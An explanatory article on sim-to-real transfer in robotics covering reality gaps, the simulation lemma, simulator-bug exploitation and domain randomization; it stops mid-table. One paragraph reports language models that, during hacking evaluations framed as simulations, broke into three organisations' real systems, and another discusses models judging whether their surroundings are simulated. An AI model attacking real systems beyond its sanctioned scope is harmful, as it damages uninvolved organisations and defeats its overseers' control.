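# Sim-to-real transfer and the feedback loops between simulations and the world

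## Simulation training and the routes from simulator to world

Sim-to-real transfer means taking behaviour that a machine learned in a computer simulation and running it on physical hardware or in a live system. Robotics engineers use it for walking machines, racing drones and robot arms. Every simulation is an approximation, so behaviour that scores well in one can fail outside it. Once a trained system acts in the world, it also produces records and changes its surroundings, and engineers build the next simulator or model partly from those records and changes.

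### A robot learning to walk

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk at a commanded speed and turning rate. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's control software. It runs a policy, which is a rule that turns the robot's observations into an action at every time step. Here the policy is a neural network. The action sets targets for the joints, and simpler controllers then convert those targets into motor torque. The simulator is a program that computes the robot's state a moment later from its current state and an action, accounting for gravity, friction and the contact of feet with the ground.

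At each time step, the training program computes a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Seo and colleagues use fewer than ten reward terms, while humanoid projects often use more than twenty. The robot earns reward for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a suitable height, and not having fallen. It loses reward for a leaning torso, extreme joint positions, crossed or badly angled feet, and jerky changes of action. The attempt ends if any part other than a foot touches the ground.

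Training aims to maximize the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, a sum of these rewards in which later ones count for less. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For walking, Seo and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.97$ worked well. At that value, a reward 23 steps ahead counts for about half as much as one now, and a reward 100 steps ahead for about 5 percent. For copying long human movements such as a dance, they preferred 0.99, at which a reward counts for half as much when it is about 69 steps ahead.

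Thousands of simulated copies of the robot practise at once. In each copy, the policy picks an action, the simulator computes the result, and the program stores the step in memory. A second set of networks learns from these steps to estimate an action's discounted return, and the program adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. Every ten seconds, each simulated robot gets a new random speed command. One in five of these commands is zero, so that the robot also learns to stand still.

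All this takes 15 minutes on one graphics card. Seo and colleagues then ran saved copies of the networks on real robots, the G1 and another humanoid called the Booster T1. Running a simulator-trained policy on a real robot without further training on that robot is called zero-shot transfer. The paper gives much more evidence from simulation than from hardware, though. Its learning curves plot reward in simulation, and its hardware results are demonstrations (including a dance of more than two minutes) without a real-world success rate.

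The case for practising in simulation is mostly practical. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, point out that simulated robots can run faster than real time and in parallel, that an untrained policy cannot hurt anyone, and that an experimenter can repeat a trial exactly. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) says reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, stays mainly inside simulators because real data is scarce and the consequences of bad actions are intolerable. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment in which a small wheeled robot needed 65 hours of real driving to develop collision-free navigation. Somebody also has to keep a real robot powered, return it to the start and repair it when it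 breaks.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues write the robot's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{O}, \gamma)$$

For the walking robot, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The transition dynamics $\mathcal{T}$ give the next state, or the probabilities of different next states, from the current state and action. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward function, $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of possible sensor readings, $\mathcal{O}$ the sensor model that links a state to a reading, and $\gamma$ the discount factor.

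"Partially observable" means that the agent gets readings and not the state itself. Joint sensors do not reveal how slippery the next patch of floor is. The agent therefore keeps a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over states that it updates from past readings and actions, and the policy $\pi$ maps beliefs to actions. (In practice engineers often replace the belief with a compact list of features computed from the raw sensor data.) The expected discounted return of a policy in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is then

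$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\right]$$

with the average running over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces in $\mathcal{M}$.

Now put two such processes side by side, a simulated one $\mathcal{M}_s$ and the real one $\mathcal{M}_r$. The reality gap is the difference between them. Its two main parts are a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

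$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ is some measure of how much two distributions differ. For states and actions that occur in the real system, it measures how far the simulator's next state or sensor reading departs from the real one. Actuation and system design add further differences.

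The performance gap is a property of one particular policy. Write $J_s(\pi)$ for the policy's expected discounted return in the simulator and $J_r(\pi)$ for its return in the real system. The gap is the distance between the two:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = |J_s(\pi) - J_r(\pi)|$$

The loss in performance on transfer can be small even when the reality gap is large. Suppose a cart must reach a mark one metre away. The simulated motor moves the cart exactly as far as commanded, but the real motor moves it only 80 percent as far. A policy that issues the single command "one metre" reaches the mark in simulation but stops 20 centimetres short in the world. A second policy measures the remaining distance at each step and commands half of it. Its error shrinks by a factor of 0.5 per step in simulation and 0.6 in reality, so after ten steps the cart is about 1 millimetre from the mark in the simulator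 and about 6 millimetres from it in the world. The simulator is equally wrong in both cases, but the second policy uses feedback to correct most of the resulting error.

Errors also do no harm if the policy never relies on the part of the simulator that contains them. For example, wrong colours in the simulator do not affect a robot that senses only by sonar. Jakobi turned these two observations into conditions for transfer. A controller should depend only on the features that the simulation deliberately models, and it should tolerate inaccuracies in how those features are modelled. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot replicate the world exactly and does not need to. They cite work in which a learned model that was accurate near high-scoring behaviour led to better control than a model of uniform accuracy. In other work they cite, simulator parameters tuned for control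 performance worked better than the most likely physical values.

Conversely, a policy whose score depends on a quirk of the simulator may fail badly because of a physical discrepancy that barely affects $G_{\text{dyn}}$.

In the survey's formalism, the objective of transfer is to choose the policy that minimises $G_{\text{perf}}$. Taken literally, this is too weak, because a robot that immediately falls over in both environments can have a performance gap of zero. An engineer wants a high real return $J_r(\pi)$, and a small performance gap is valuable because it makes the simulated return a usable estimate of the real one.

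Researchers in evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds robot controllers by mutation and selection, ran early experiments on the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulation from measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or seek light. For each task, they did five runs with no simulated noise, five with noise at the measured level and five with double that level. Then they loaded the networks onto the real robot and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. For obstacle avoidance, the averages were 6.2 without noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double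 noise; for light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are subjective and come from few runs, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the failures are more convincing. One network from the noiseless simulator circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which the real robot could not do. A light seeker from the double-noise simulator needed random sensor fluctuations to drive it forwards, so it jittered from side to side on the real robot, whose sensors were less noisy. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites an earlier study of noise in simulations, from 1990.

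### Four routes into the world, and what comes back

Deployment is the obvious way for a simulated outcome to become a real one. Engineers copy the policy onto hardware, watch it, and find mismatches such as a sensor error or an effect that nobody modelled. They then correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues want training to take minutes because this cycle repeats until the policy is reliable. The general recipe in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey also ends with adjusting the simulation to real performance and retraining. The data that the robot records are closed-loop, meaning that the policy under study chose the actions, so they leave out situations the policy avoids. For example, a walking robot that never steps on ice supplies no data about walking on it.

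A prediction can affect the world without a robot, because people act on it. If a model predicts that a patient is at high risk of illness and a doctor treats the patient in time, the prediction has helped prevent the outcome it described. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as two repeating steps, in which someone fits a model and its deployment then shifts the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws it as a cycle from prediction to environment to new training data. This feedback is easy to miss because the changed outcomes are mixed in with ordinary records. In the medical example, the new data include a patient who had alarming signs but stayed well. If the records omit the treatment, a model retrained on them can underestimate the danger of those signs. Social scientists have long discussed this problem, and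 Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the discussion through twentieth-century authors including Robert Merton and Herbert Simon.

Digital twins have a feedback loop by design. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a twin as a virtual representation of a particular system that continually takes in data from it, can predict, and informs decisions about it. Two-way interaction is central to the definition, so an ordinary simulation of a wind farm does not qualify. A twin of the wind farm would take in its sensor data, update its estimate of the farm's condition and help set the controls, perhaps within the same minute. Other twins work more slowly. An airline might update an engine's twin after each flight and use it to schedule maintenance, and doctors might update a tumour's twin after each scan to inform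 treatment. Whether a person makes the final decision or software acts directly, the next measurement comes from a system that the model has already influenced. The National Academies warn that this coupling may produce its own instabilities, which testing the model or inspecting the machine separately might not reveal.

The remaining route is an accident, in which nobody decides to move anything from the simulator to the world. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's language models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access. Information about such accidents comes back as transcripts, and only if somebody looks at them. Anthropic found these cases by searching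 old evaluation runs. It plans more training in response to one of the models' actions, so this route also produces material for a later model.

### Two meanings of "reversing" sim-to-real

People can mean two unrelated things when they speak of turning sim-to-real around.

One is an engineering method called real-to-sim. Engineers use scans, logs or measurements of a real place or machine to build a simulation or correct an existing one. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the data as a set of triples $(z, a, z')$, each consisting of a reading, an action, and the reading that followed. Engineers try to infer from such data what shape objects have, how they move and respond to force, and what they look like. This is an inverse problem, so several answers may fit the data, and any errors in the engineers' estimates carry over into the simulator. For example, if a block resists a push, the block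 may be heavy, the table may be rough, or both.

In the other reversal, an agent acts on a real system that it mistakes for a simulated one, as in the Anthropic incidents. The term simulation awareness covers an agent's stated or inferred view that its surroundings are simulated, whether that view is right or wrong. An agent can mistake the world for a simulator even when the simulator matches it perfectly, with $G_{\text{dyn}}$ and $G_{\text{perc}}$ both at zero. The mistake may become more likely in that case, because the agent could not tell the two apart from its readings. Anthropic says that its own tests of this kind commonly include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target is not clear evidence to a model that the target is real.

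## Why behaviour that works in simulation fails in the world

When a policy fails on real hardware, the cause is usually something its simulator left out or got wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list many such errors, most with a typical symptom. The symptoms are illustrations, so an engineer can use the list to learn what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Where simulators go wrong

Contact and friction cause many of the failures when robots handle objects. As a gripper closes on a cup, the materials deform, friction changes with sliding speed, and the surfaces can stick, slip or separate. Simulators save computing time by treating contact as a few points, simplifying the friction law, or putting an imaginary spring and damper between the two bodies. They also replace detailed surfaces with simple shapes and check for collisions only at intervals. Because of these approximations, a cup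 that the gripper holds firmly in simulation may slip in the real world.

Lin and Sun (2025) point out in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the driving simulator CARLA similarly does not fully capture changes in tyre friction, which makes driving policies unstable on slippery surfaces. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes to a stop in about 25 metres if the friction coefficient is 0.8 (roughly a dry road), and in about 68 metres if it is 0.3. A car whose policy learned on the dry road to brake 30 metres before an obstacle would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second on the slippery road.

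Most simulators also treat a robot's parts as rigid. Real links bend and vibrate under load, and gears have backlash, a little free play between the teeth. One degree of play in the shoulder of an 80-centimetre arm can put the hand 14 millimetres from the position calculated from the motor's angle, which is enough to miss a screw hole.

Simulated motors tend to deliver exactly the torque the policy commands, without delay. Real motors respond late, fail to respond to very small commands, and can change their torque only at a limited rate. Manufacturers add filters and current limits that the robot's owner often cannot inspect. Available torque also depends on battery voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. A jump that works in simulation can fall short on the robot because the motors draw the most power, which lowers the voltage, just when the jump requires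 full torque.

Sensors, motor electronics and communication links all introduce delay. Feedback can make up for a weak motor, as in the earlier cart example, but delay makes feedback less reliable. Suppose a cart is one metre from its mark and its policy always commands the full remaining distance. Without delay, the cart arrives in one step and stays there. If each reading is one step old, the policy commands a second metre after the cart has already arrived, and the cart ends up a metre past the mark. It later returns, overshoots the other way, and keeps oscillating forever.

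Numerical integration is a less visible source of error. A simulator advances time in small steps, and the simplest method, Euler's, holds speed and force constant during each step. For a weight on a spring with angular frequency $\omega$, this multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$ in every step of length $\Delta t$, although a real spring never gains energy by itself. With $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.1$, the energy grows by 1 percent per step, and after 100 steps the weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with. Shorter steps and more accurate formulas reduce the error but take more computing time.

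Cameras and other sensors differ from their simulated versions in many small ways. Simple rendering leaves out lens flare and the distortion caused by recording an image line by line. Real depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, laser scanners return different signals from different materials, and motion sensors drift. Many simulators represent these effects as independent random noise of fixed size, which a policy can learn to average away. If each of 100 readings has an independent error of about 1 centimetre, their average is off by about 1 millimetre. But averaging does not reduce a drift of 1 centimetre that affects all the readings.

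People are especially hard to simulate. Simulators usually represent them as figures with preset movements and a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to depend on those reactions. For instance, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot may not learn to stop for them.

Even a simulator that matched the robot at delivery becomes less accurate as the robot wears. Joints loosen, stiffness changes, and motors behave differently when hot. Engineers also add protections to the real robot that the simulator lacks, such as virtual walls or a gradual stop when messages are lost. A policy trained without these protections may respond poorly when one takes effect.

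### How small errors compound

Small errors at each step of a simulation can add up to a large error over many steps. The error of one step can be measured by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the simulator's prediction of the next state into the true distribution. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then after $H$ steps the simulated and real distributions over states differ by at most $\min(1, H\varepsilon)$, according to a lemma in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026). With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound allows a difference of 0.1 after 100 steps and complete disagreement after 1,000.

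The simulation lemma turns this drift into a bound on the return. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it, and textbooks and papers now use several versions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments. Then for any policy, the simulated and real returns differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

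The derivation is short. Write $V(s)$ for the policy's real expected return from state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ for its simulated return. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the real and simulated probabilities of the next state $s'$ when the policy chooses the action. The current reward is the same in both environments and cancels, which leaves

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\right] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s)\left[V(s') - \hat V(s')\right]$$

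The first sum is the damage from one wrong prediction. Since every $V(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, misplacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes the expected value by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is the disagreement inherited from later steps, and it cannot exceed $\Delta$, the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. So

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma\Delta$$

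and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9$, out of a maximum return of 100. An error of a tenth of a percent per step can therefore reduce the return by up to about a tenth of the maximum. The effect is largest in long tasks, because the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of only 0.09 out of a maximum of 10, or 0.9 percent.

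The real loss is usually well below the bound. One reason is that the derivation charges for a new error at every step, even after the simulated and real trajectories have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two distributions, which keeps at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of itself at each step. Their exact bound is

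$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which gives 9.0 in place of 9.9. The improvement is larger when the simulator is worse. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the older formula allows an error of 198 on a scale that ends at 100, while the exact one gives 66.

Lobel and Parr also construct an extreme case that reaches their bound. In robot terms, a machine earns 1 point for every step it stays upright. The simulated machine never falls, while the real one has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of falling permanently. The simulator's only error is therefore to omit an irreversible move from the best possible state to the worst. Most modelling errors instead lead to states of similar value, or to states from which the robot can recover using feedback.

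The lemma also assumes that every state has the largest error, but a policy visits only some states. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator. This version has an extra factor of two, but the bound still falls to about 2 if the error of 0.001 occurs on only a tenth of those steps.

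Total variation ignores distance, which is a problem for many robots. If a simulator without randomness places a cart one millimetre from where the real cart lands, the two distributions do not overlap, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. For continuous systems, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer measures that also count how far the probability has to move.

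Checking a simulator against old data doesn't make it safe to trust for a new policy. The survey on model-based learning gives a second version of the lemma that starts from the average error on recorded data, but it needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Training in simulation changes the policy, often a great deal, so the simulator's error on the original data can stay small while its error under the new policy grows.

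### Why picking the best simulated score makes matters worse

The simulation lemma holds for any policy, but engineers deploy the one that scored highest in simulation among the many candidates searched during training. A policy can score high because it is good or because the simulator overestimates how well it performs, and selecting by simulated score does not separate the two cases.

Suppose 100 policies would each earn a return of 50 in the world, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5 to each score. The score of a policy picked at random is then a fair estimate of its real return. But the highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the policy with the highest simulated score gets about 62.5 in simulation and 50 in the world. This performance gap of 12.5 comes entirely from the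 selection. With 1,000 candidates, the highest simulated score rises to about 66, and that policy's real return is still 50.

Choosing by simulated score is still worthwhile when the policies differ in quality. If their true returns also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the winner of 100 scores about 68 in simulation and earns about 59 in the world. That is better than a random pick, though only half of the apparent improvement is real. (In actual training, similar policies share similar errors, so a million small variations do not amount to a million independent draws.)

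Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias. They describe a simulator by its physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and treat these as random draws because nobody knows the true values. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected return of the policy with network weights $\theta$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. Training on $n$ sampled simulators maximises the average $\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta, \xi_i)$. The bias is

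$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The left-hand term is the winner's expected score in simulation, and the right-hand term is the best expected return any policy can achieve across the whole range of parameters. In the example with equal policies, these are 62.5 and 50.

The bias cannot be negative. For any draw of simulators, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best policy, so the same is true of their averages. Muratore and colleagues also prove that the expected winning score never rises as $n$ increases, so the bias shrinks or stays the same. In the example, averaging over 25 independent simulators cuts the standard deviation of the error from 5 to 1 and the winner's score from 62.5 to 52.5. This is one reason for training across many simulated variants.

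The proof requires the real system to come from the same distribution as the simulators, a condition that a real robot may not meet. If every sampled simulator omits backlash, averaging over more of them does nothing to account for it. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition for a physical machine.

They also tested transfer on two machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball in its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware, these policies failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 trials with the pole. Policies trained on many variants of the simulator mostly transferred. The researchers suspected that the plate policies failed because of a wrong friction value, and the cart policies because of a worn plastic gear whose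 effects the simulator left out. They did not test the friction explanation by training more policies with altered values. The trials also do not show how much of the failure came from selecting policies that scored well in one simulator and how much came from wrong parameter values.

### Exploiting simulator bugs

Training can learn to exploit a simulator bug that reliably produces reward, whereas random errors mislead it by chance. Each small change in behaviour that leads towards the bug raises the score, so the training program keeps it and tries further changes. Dann and colleagues argue that average accuracy gives little protection, because a simulator can predict 99 percent of transitions correctly and still get one wrong that a policy can learn to reach repeatedly.

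*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects such stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Karl Sims was evolving creatures to swim. His simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when things moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

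Another simulator, for soft-bodied robots, used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a handful of cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, and these repeated pushes made the creatures vibrate, which moved them across the ground. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the program calculated the time step.

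In a third case, in 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores suspiciously early. The software was applying a force that would have been dangerous on real equipment and was too large for the computer to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

The collection also includes tall creatures that scored well for speed by falling over. The fault was in the scoring, since the physics was sound and a real copy would topple in the same way. Testing on hardware exposes a physics bug but can leave a badly chosen reward in place. Researchers remembered these cases because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. It does show that a learner needs little understanding to find them, since blind mutation and selection were enough.

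A 2026 experiment by Dann and colleagues produced a related failure without a coding bug. They trained neural networks to act as simulators, each from a million steps of experience in an original environment, and then trained a new policy using only that simulator. Standard simulators, trained for accurate prediction on data from a reward-seeking agent, produced policies that failed in the original environment in three of four control tasks. When data collection instead targeted places where the simulator predicted badly, the policies came close to the best possible return in all four. The original environment was a physics program, so the result concerns transfer between simulators. A policy can fail in this way simply because the learned model is poor where the task requires accuracy.

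In a separate test by the same group, on a pendulum, collecting data this way raised the simulator's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error in the regions where the motion is most sensitive from 0.178 to 0.081. Choosing between the two simulators by average accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the one with more than twice the error in those regions.

Practising on real hardware does not remove the problem altogether. The 2018 collection recounts how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

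## Training across many simulated variants

A policy trained in a single simulator can come to depend on that simulator's friction or lighting, much as Thompson's circuit depended on one chip. Domain randomization trains one policy in many versions of the simulator, so a trick that works in only one of them earns little reward.

### Drawing a new variant for every attempt

An engineer starts with a simulator that roughly matches the real machine and lists the ways the simulator might be inaccurate. Each one becomes a parameter with a range, such as friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its measured value. At the start of each training episode (one attempt at the task), the program draws a value for every parameter and normally keeps those values until the episode ends. Training otherwise proceeds as usual, and the policy does not receive the drawn values.

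Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which the program draws the parameters $\xi$, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the resulting variant. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \nu}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in their models, often optimises for the worst case instead. With $\Xi$ as the set of allowed parameter values, that objective is

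$$\pi_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J(\pi, \xi)$$

Suppose the floor is dry in 80 percent of the variants and slippery in the rest. A fast gait scores 100 on a dry floor and 0 on a slippery one, where the robot falls. A slow gait scores 60 on both. The fast gait averages 80 and the slow gait 60, so domain randomization favours the fast gait, while the worst-case objective favours the slow one. The average depends on how often each variant occurs, so when engineers choose the ranges, they are guessing how likely different conditions are. The worst-case objective doesn't require that guess, but a single far-fetched variant can determine the result.

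A third policy takes a few careful steps to check whether the feet slip, then picks a gait. If testing takes 5 points off the score, the policy gets 95 on a dry floor and 55 on a slippery one. Its average is 87, better than either fixed gait, though the slow gait is still better under the worst-case objective, by 60 to 55. The third policy needs memory, because a moment later the robot's current readings may no longer show that a foot slipped. Engineers supply the memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one time step to the next, or by giving the policy a list of recent readings and actions.

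### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out how much such a policy can lose in the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ variants and assume that one of them is exactly the real system. Training draws all variants with equal probability and, by assumption, finds the policy with the best average return, memory included. The loss is the difference between the best return anyone could get in the real system, $V^*_{\text{real}}$, and the return this policy gets there:

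$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

The performance gap defined earlier is a different quantity, since it compares one policy's simulated and real returns.

The central step of the proof assumes that some policy loses at most $C$ in every variant. Its average loss is then at most $C$. The policy from domain randomization has the highest average return, so its average loss cannot be larger, and its losses over all $M$ variants add up to at most $MC$. No loss is negative, so even if the whole sum falls on the real system, the gap is at most $MC$.

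What remains is to construct such a policy. If any two variants differ clearly in how they respond to at least one action in one state, the policy can try those revealing actions, eliminate variants until one is left, and then act optimally. The cost of this search hardly depends on the length of the task, $H$ steps, and the resulting bound grows only with powers of $\log H$. When some variants are nearly alike, the policy may never find out which one it is in. Chen and colleagues then use a policy that learns while it acts, and get

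$$\text{Gap} = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

Ignoring the logarithm, a task 100 times as long has a total loss only 10 times as large, so the loss per step shrinks. They also prove that in the hardest cases no policy can avoid a loss that grows with $\sqrt{H}$. They argue that without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$.

The constant $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other when it heads there directly. $D$ has to be finite, which excludes a machine that can break permanently or an object that stays on the floor once dropped. Without this assumption, the loss can again grow in proportion to $H$.

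The bound is also loose. If we ignore the logarithm and set the hidden constant to 1, then with $M = 100$ and $D = 10$ the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after 100 million steps, or about 96 days at 12 decisions per second. The bound helps explain why randomization with memory can work without real data, but it does not predict how well a particular robot will do.

Real parameters vary continuously, so the number of variants is infinite. For that case, Chen and colleagues require the policy to earn similar returns in variants close to the real system. The main term of their bound is divided by the share of variants that are that close. If "close" means falling within the right tenth of the range for each of six parameters, that share is one in a million.

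### Coloured shapes and a robot hand

Researchers trained networks across many simulated variants before there was a theory of the practice. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained object detectors, which did not choose actions, to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Their simulator covered every surface with random colours, gradients or chequered patterns, none of them meant to look realistic, and varied the lights, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table. They hoped that a real image would look to the network like one more variation.

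On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the detectors were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. A robot that used two of the detectors to find its target picked it up in 38 of 40 trials. Tobin and colleagues also removed some of the variations to see which mattered. Leaving the extra objects out of training raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference.

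*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to physics as well as appearance. The team, at the AI company OpenAI, used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had to turn a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. In training, the block's size varied by up to 5 percent either way, masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, and joint damping ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its normal value. The team also added crude substitutes for effects that the simulator lacked, including a simple model of backlash, delayed and noisy actions, and small random forces on the block. Following Jakobi's first condition, they did not give the policy the hand's touch-sensor readings, which would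 have been hard to simulate.

To see what the randomization contributed, the team trained five policies and gave each ten trials on the real hand, alternating between them in case the hand changed during the tests. The policy trained with every kind of randomization reached a median of 13 targets in a row, while the one trained with none had a median of 0. Removing only the varied physics lowered the median to 2, as did removing only the substitutes for missing effects. Individual trials varied a lot, from 1 to 50 with full randomization, but the policy with no randomization never got past 6. The fully randomized policy still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said she was "kind of amazed" by the results, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*.

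The team's evidence on memory is more mixed. The recurrent policy reached its median of 13 on the real hand, while two policies without memory reached 3.5 and 3. But the team ran these tests at different times, on a hand that kept breaking and changed with each repair. Those differences could have mattered a great deal, since the same recurrent policy had a median of 2 when the team ran it again in 2019 on modified hardware. The simulated results are better evidence. In simulation, memory helped when the variants differed and made no difference when there was only one, as one would expect if the policy uses its memory to identify the variant. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, the researchers could also use the numbers stored in its memory to predict correctly, in 80 percent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

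### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the 2018 ranges took months of manual tuning. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced this with an algorithm called automatic domain randomization. Every physical parameter starts at a single calibrated value, so at first there is only one variant. The program then repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the other parameters at random and counts the policy's successes. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. A high average moves that end outwards by a fixed step and a low average moves it back inwards, so training gets harder only as the policy improves.

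The team measured the breadth of the ranges by the average logarithm of their widths. If parameter $i$ runs from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$ and there are $d$ parameters, the breadth is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

in units called nats per dimension. An increase of 0.69 means that the typical range has doubled in width. The team tested six policies on the block task, with 500 trials each in simulation and ten on the real hand:

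| Ranges used in training | Breadth (nats per dimension) | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | −0.348 (upper bound) | 50 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
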